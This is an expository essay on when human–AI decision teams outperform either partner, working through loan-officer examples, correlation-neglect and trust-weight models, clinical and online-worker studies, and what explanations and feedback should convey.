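A team can do better than either partner alone only if each partner is right in some cases where the other is wrong. In the earlier example with 100 applications, the loan officer gets 70 right and the network 80, so together they need to get at least 81 right. The officer can improve on the network only in the 15 cases where she is right and it is wrong. Without those cases, she could at best match the network, even if she judged its advice perfectly. She would also have nothing to gain from its advice if there were no cases where only the network is right, and here there are 25.

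She must also be able to tell whose answer to use. With switch rate $s$ and hold rate $h$, the team beats the network only if the network's errors that she catches outnumber the correct recommendations that she rejects:

$$15h > 25(1-s)$$

The team beats her own score only if $25s > 15(1-h)$. When both rates are 0.6, she catches nine errors and rejects ten correct recommendations, so the team scores 79.

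### When appropriate reliance is enough

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call complementary performance "synergy". They proved that two conditions like these are necessary and sufficient for synergy, as long as the final decision always keeps an answer that both partners gave. If the agent is more accurate than the person, the first condition is enough, because a team that beats the agent also beats the person.

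They count reliance as appropriate if people accept more than 50% of correct advice and reject more than 50% of wrong advice. The officer meets this standard, with both rates at 60%, but the team still does worse than the network alone, so appropriate reliance in this sense doesn't guarantee synergy.

Campagner and colleagues list eight extra conditions, any one of which is supposed to close the gap. One applies when the agent is more accurate than the person and she wrongly gives in more often than she wrongly resists. Suppose the officer switches in 20 of the 25 cases where she should switch, and holds firm in nine of the 15 where she should hold firm. She wrongly gives in six times and wrongly resists five times, so the condition is met, and the team gets 84 right.

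Six of the eight conditions guarantee synergy, but the other two, as printed, do not. One of the two requires the person to wrongly resist more often than she wrongly gives in, and to rightly give in more often than she rightly resists. The officer with two rates of 60% satisfies it (10 against 6, and 15 against 9), yet her team scores 79 and the network alone scores 80. The condition guarantees only that the team beats the weaker partner, and its mirror image has the same fault.

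Campagner and colleagues also analysed seven clinical datasets in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's diagnosis, and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in five of them. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Task (Campagner and colleagues) | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Switch rate | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
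| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

Only the last three teams achieved synergy. In the other four, the AI was better than the doctors, and the teams seem to have failed because the doctors relied on it too little. In Campagner and colleagues' data, these doctors rejected between 59% and 84% of the correct advice that could have fixed their own mistakes. The paper describes a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but the doctors in these four studies kept at least 85% of their right answers when the AI was wrong.

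### Counting the same evidence twice

Partners who have read the same file tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, February 2026) models this mathematically. Suppose the officer has to estimate how much a borrower will repay, and the loss is the average squared error. The evidence consists of many small, independent cues, such as a payslip or a missed payment. The officer sees some of them and the agent sees others, and each reports the average of what they have seen.

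The model measures knowledge as precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The prior precision $\tau_0$ covers what anyone would know before looking at the application. The officer's cues add precision $\tau_H$ and the agent's add $\tau_A$. The overlap $\lambda$ is the share of the agent's cues that the officer already has. The shared cues can't outnumber her own, so

$$0 \le \lambda \le \min\!\left(\frac{\tau_H}{\tau_A},\, 1\right).$$

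If the agent has twice as much evidence as she does, for example, the overlap can be at most a half.

Now suppose she treats the agent's report as independent of her own evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect. She weights the prior, her own signal and the agent's by their precisions and divides by the total, $T = \tau_0 + \tau_H + \tau_A$. If the three errors really were independent, her loss would be $1/T$. But the shared cues push her signal and the agent's in the same direction, which adds a second term:

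$$L_{\text{team}} = \frac{1}{T} + \frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2}$$

If the prior has a precision of 1 and each partner has a precision of 2, either partner alone has a loss of $1/(1+2) = 1/3$. Together, $T = 5$ and the loss is $0.2 + 0.16\lambda$. This exceeds 1/3 when the overlap is above about 0.83, so the officer and the agent then do worse together than either would alone. An overlap that high is possible because the two have equal precision.

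| Overlap | She treats the report as independent | She weights the report correctly | The agent reports only its new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.280 | 0.273 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.344 | 0.322 | 0.313 |
| 1 | 0.360 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

Overlap increases her loss mainly by leaving her less to learn from the agent. When it rises from 0 to 0.5, her loss grows by 0.08, and double-counting accounts for only about 0.007 of that. But when there is almost nothing to learn, a small penalty from double-counting is enough to make the agent's help harmful. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues proved the general version of this result. For squared error and similar losses, the benefit of assistance equals the value of the agent's new information minus the loss caused by the person's errors in using it.

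With the same prior and officer as before and an overlap of 0.75, the best arrangement also changes as the agent improves.

| Agent's precision | Officer alone | Agent alone | Team | Lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.344 | Officer |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.320 | Team |
| 2.5 | 0.333 | 0.286 | 0.306 | Agent |

A weak agent mostly repeats what its human partner already knows, and a strong agent does better without the partner's mistakes. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues conclude that the agent alone will eventually outperform the team if agents keep improving and people don't learn to use them better. This happens only because the person gives the agent's report the wrong weight, since someone who weighted it correctly would never do worse than the agent.

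The overlap doesn't shrink just because the agent gets better. If a new version draws more cues at random from the same pool, the share already familiar to the officer stays roughly the same. To lower the overlap, developers would have to give the agent a new kind of source, such as bank transactions that the officer never sees.

### How much weight to give the agent

In November 2026, the same six researchers extended the model to yes-or-no decisions in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). Each partner's evidence is a number, positive for "yes" and negative for "no", and farther from zero when the evidence is stronger. A person who ignores the overlap multiplies the agent's number by a trust weight $\beta$ and adds the result to her own. With $\beta = 1$ she takes the agent's evidence at face value, and a smaller weight means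 undertrust.

In this model, a more capable agent can make the team less accurate. Suppose a person is right 76.0% of the time alone, the overlap is 0.9, and she takes the agent at face value. As the agent's own accuracy rises from 53% to 65%, the team's falls from 75.9% to 75.1%. The team returns to 76.0% when the agent reaches about 74%. A weak agent gives double weight to a few of her cues at the expense of the rest, and a slightly better one does this to more of them. Once the agent covers most of her evidence, the double weight is spread nearly evenly and does little harm. The effect is surprising but small, with a loss of under one percentage point in this example.

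Undertrust softens it. At the team's lowest point, a person who gave the agent half weight would be right 75.8% of the time. Only the ratio of the two weights matters for a yes-or-no decision, so Kong and colleagues' formulas for the optimal weights also give the best trust level for someone who ignores the overlap:

$$\beta^{*} = \frac{\tau_H(1-\lambda)}{\tau_H - \lambda\tau_A}$$

With an overlap of 0.5, the best weight is 0.67 for an agent half as capable as the person, 1 for an equally capable agent, and 2 for an agent one and a half times as capable. Undertrust therefore helps the person with a weaker agent, but she should give a stronger agent's report more weight than face value, because it already contains much of her own evidence.

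Double-counting doesn't make equal partners less accurate here, whatever the overlap, although it makes the person too confident. In the February model, equal partners could do worse together than apart, because an overconfident estimate of an amount is too far from the prior. So how much double-counting matters depends on the kind of decision.

An MIT press release of 30 November, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (WebWire), describes the November paper. It names Kong as lead author, discusses trust and double-counting, and announces a presentation at the NeurIPS conference. It also claims that a team with high overlap and strong correlation neglect will perform worse than either partner alone. That can happen in the February model but not in the November one, where the team always does at least as well as its weaker member.

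Kong and colleagues tested their model on existing records of 315 online workers. The workers had answered multiple-choice questions on maths, physics and morality, first alone and then with GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, both models from 2024. Their overall accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI help. Workers with GPT-4o reached 85.1%, below the 88.4% GPT-4o scored alone. Workers with Llama reached 79.5%, compared with 78.7% for Llama alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

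Estimated overlap was only 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, and the estimated trust weight was 0.285. At that level of trust, the model predicts harm only if overlap exceeds 0.86, so the data can't test its most striking prediction. Kong and colleagues could rule out that workers ignored overlap completely, but could not estimate how much workers allowed for it. The low trust weight is also hard to interpret. The researchers calculated the agent's evidence from how often it answered each question correctly in up to 50 attempts. Workers saw only one response, so some of their apparent distrust may be a lack of information.

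Researchers raised the joint performance of workers and GPT-4o by 2.6 percentage points by replacing the workers' final choices with those of a statistical rule, which followed GPT-4o in 92% of disagreements instead of 70%. Infobae's *El MIT creó un modelo que predice cuándo la IA mejora* (2026) attributes the gain to adjusting trust, but the researchers adjusted nobody's trust. For Llama, the same kind of rule lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, perhaps because the workers had judged Llama's reasoning and the rule could not.

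### Agreeing with the person or filling her gaps

These results suggest training an agent on what people get wrong. But Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) point out in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that such an agent may do badly where the person is strong. She will notice it contradicting her on cases she feels sure about, and may then ignore it on cases where she needs help.

In their model, a person who feels confident always keeps her own answer. When she is unsure, she follows the agent with probability

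$$r = 1 - (\text{share of her confident cases on which the agent disagrees}).$$

Suppose the officer is confident about half of her files and gets 90% of those right, but only 50% of the others. A gap-filling agent is right on 90% of the files she is unsure about, but contradicts her on 40% of the confident ones. She therefore follows it only 60% of the time when unsure. She gets $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 74\%$ of those files right, and 82% overall. An agreeable agent never contradicts her when she is confident, so she always follows it when unsure. But if it is right on only 60% of those files, the team gets 75% overall. An agent that agreed with her on the confident files and was right on 90% of the others would bring the team to 90%.

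Amin, Yin and Khanna proposed training two models and showing the person the more confident model's answer. They tested this on pictures of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. People alone would get 65.1% right.

| Agent (Amin, Yin and Khanna) | Agent alone | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained to agree | 61.7% | 60.7% |
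| Trained to fill gaps | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team's score | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two models, the more confident one answers | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The team with the pair of models scored highest, but it didn't achieve complementary performance, because the pair would have scored 7.5 points more without the person. Only the teams with the gap-filling agent or the single model trained for the team's score did better than either partner alone. The people in this test were also simulated. Their answers and confidence came from a pilot study, but their reliance followed the formula for $r$, so the experiment can't show whether real people would respond to agreement this way.

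If they did, the trust would be partly unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, because an agent that copied the officer's confident mistakes would earn more trust than one that corrected them. The model also assumes that agreement has no effect on a confident person's decisions, but someone who neglects correlation would take the agent's agreement as further proof and might not look for more evidence.

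An agent can avoid both problems by giving advice only when the person needs it. Forbes India's *Designing AI that keeps human decision-makers in mind* describes a simulated hiring experiment by Jann Spiess and Bryce McLaughlin in which people each made 25 decisions. Those whose algorithm gave advice only where a person was likely to be uncertain or wrong were the most accurate, ahead of those who had an ordinary predictive algorithm or no help.

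### What past success is evidence of

Suppose a bank finds that its officers and network together did better on last year's applications than either did alone. Ferrario and colleagues doubt that an applicant can learn much from this alone about whether to accept this year's decision. Nobody can calculate complementary performance until the outcomes are known, and it may not last after an update to the network or a change in how the officers work. It is also purely relative, so if the officers were right 40% of the time and the network 45%, a team that was right 50% of the time would qualify. A team can improve overall while making worse decisions for one group of applicants, and the definition doesn't include the size of the gain or the time and effort it took. They add that the idea lacks a clear theoretical basis.

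Ferrario and colleagues propose a repair that draws on computational reliabilism, which Durán helped to develop. They would assess the whole process, which consists of a type of task, an agent, and a fixed way for people to consult it. Repeated complementary performance counts as one sign that the process is reliable. Other signs include stability under updates, a valid definition of the task, and competent, well-governed users. They also want researchers to aim for "efficient" complementarity, in which the gain justifies the extra work.

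This demotion seems sensible, but of these signs, only complementary performance shows whether the person should be involved. The workers paired with GPT-4o were right 85% of the time, which might be reliable enough for many purposes, but their involvement lowered accuracy on those questions.

### What an explanation should convey

In the February model, the officer does best if the agent separates its new evidence from what she already has. At an overlap of 0.5, this cuts her loss from 0.280 to 0.250, which is lower than she could get by weighting a combined report perfectly. A useful explanation might tell her that the network used the credit history in her file, and that 14 months of bank transactions she hasn't seen also point to refusal.

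The contrastive explanations in Leofante and Lomuscio's work don't make this distinction. "With a higher income, the network would have approved the loan" shows the officer that the output depended on income. If she remembers that she has already considered income, she can treat the refusal as partly a repetition of her own view. If she doesn't, the refusal will look like a second opinion that confirms hers. To prevent this, the explanation would have to identify the source of each important input and whether she has seen it. The agent would then need a record of what she knows, which is easier to keep for documents in a file than for her experience.

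She also needs to know how reliable the agent is, compared with her, on cases like this one, because the best weight depends on both partners' abilities. Campagner and colleagues suggest treating explanations as information about the reliability of individual outputs, or as alternative hypotheses for the person to consider. A merely persuasive explanation provides neither, and in Kong and colleagues' model it would raise the trust weight without adding evidence. At a weight of 1, a weak agent can do harm once the overlap passes 0.5, but at a weight of 1.5, an overlap of 0.25 is enough.

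People may also need feedback on whether the agent was right. According to *Max-Planck-Institut*, a German news item, Julian Berger, Stefan Herzog and colleagues reanalysed 74 studies. They found that teams with explanations but no feedback clearly did worse than their better partner alone, while teams with both tended to do better. Only ten of the studies gave feedback and none varied it within an experiment, so other differences between the studies could explain the pattern.
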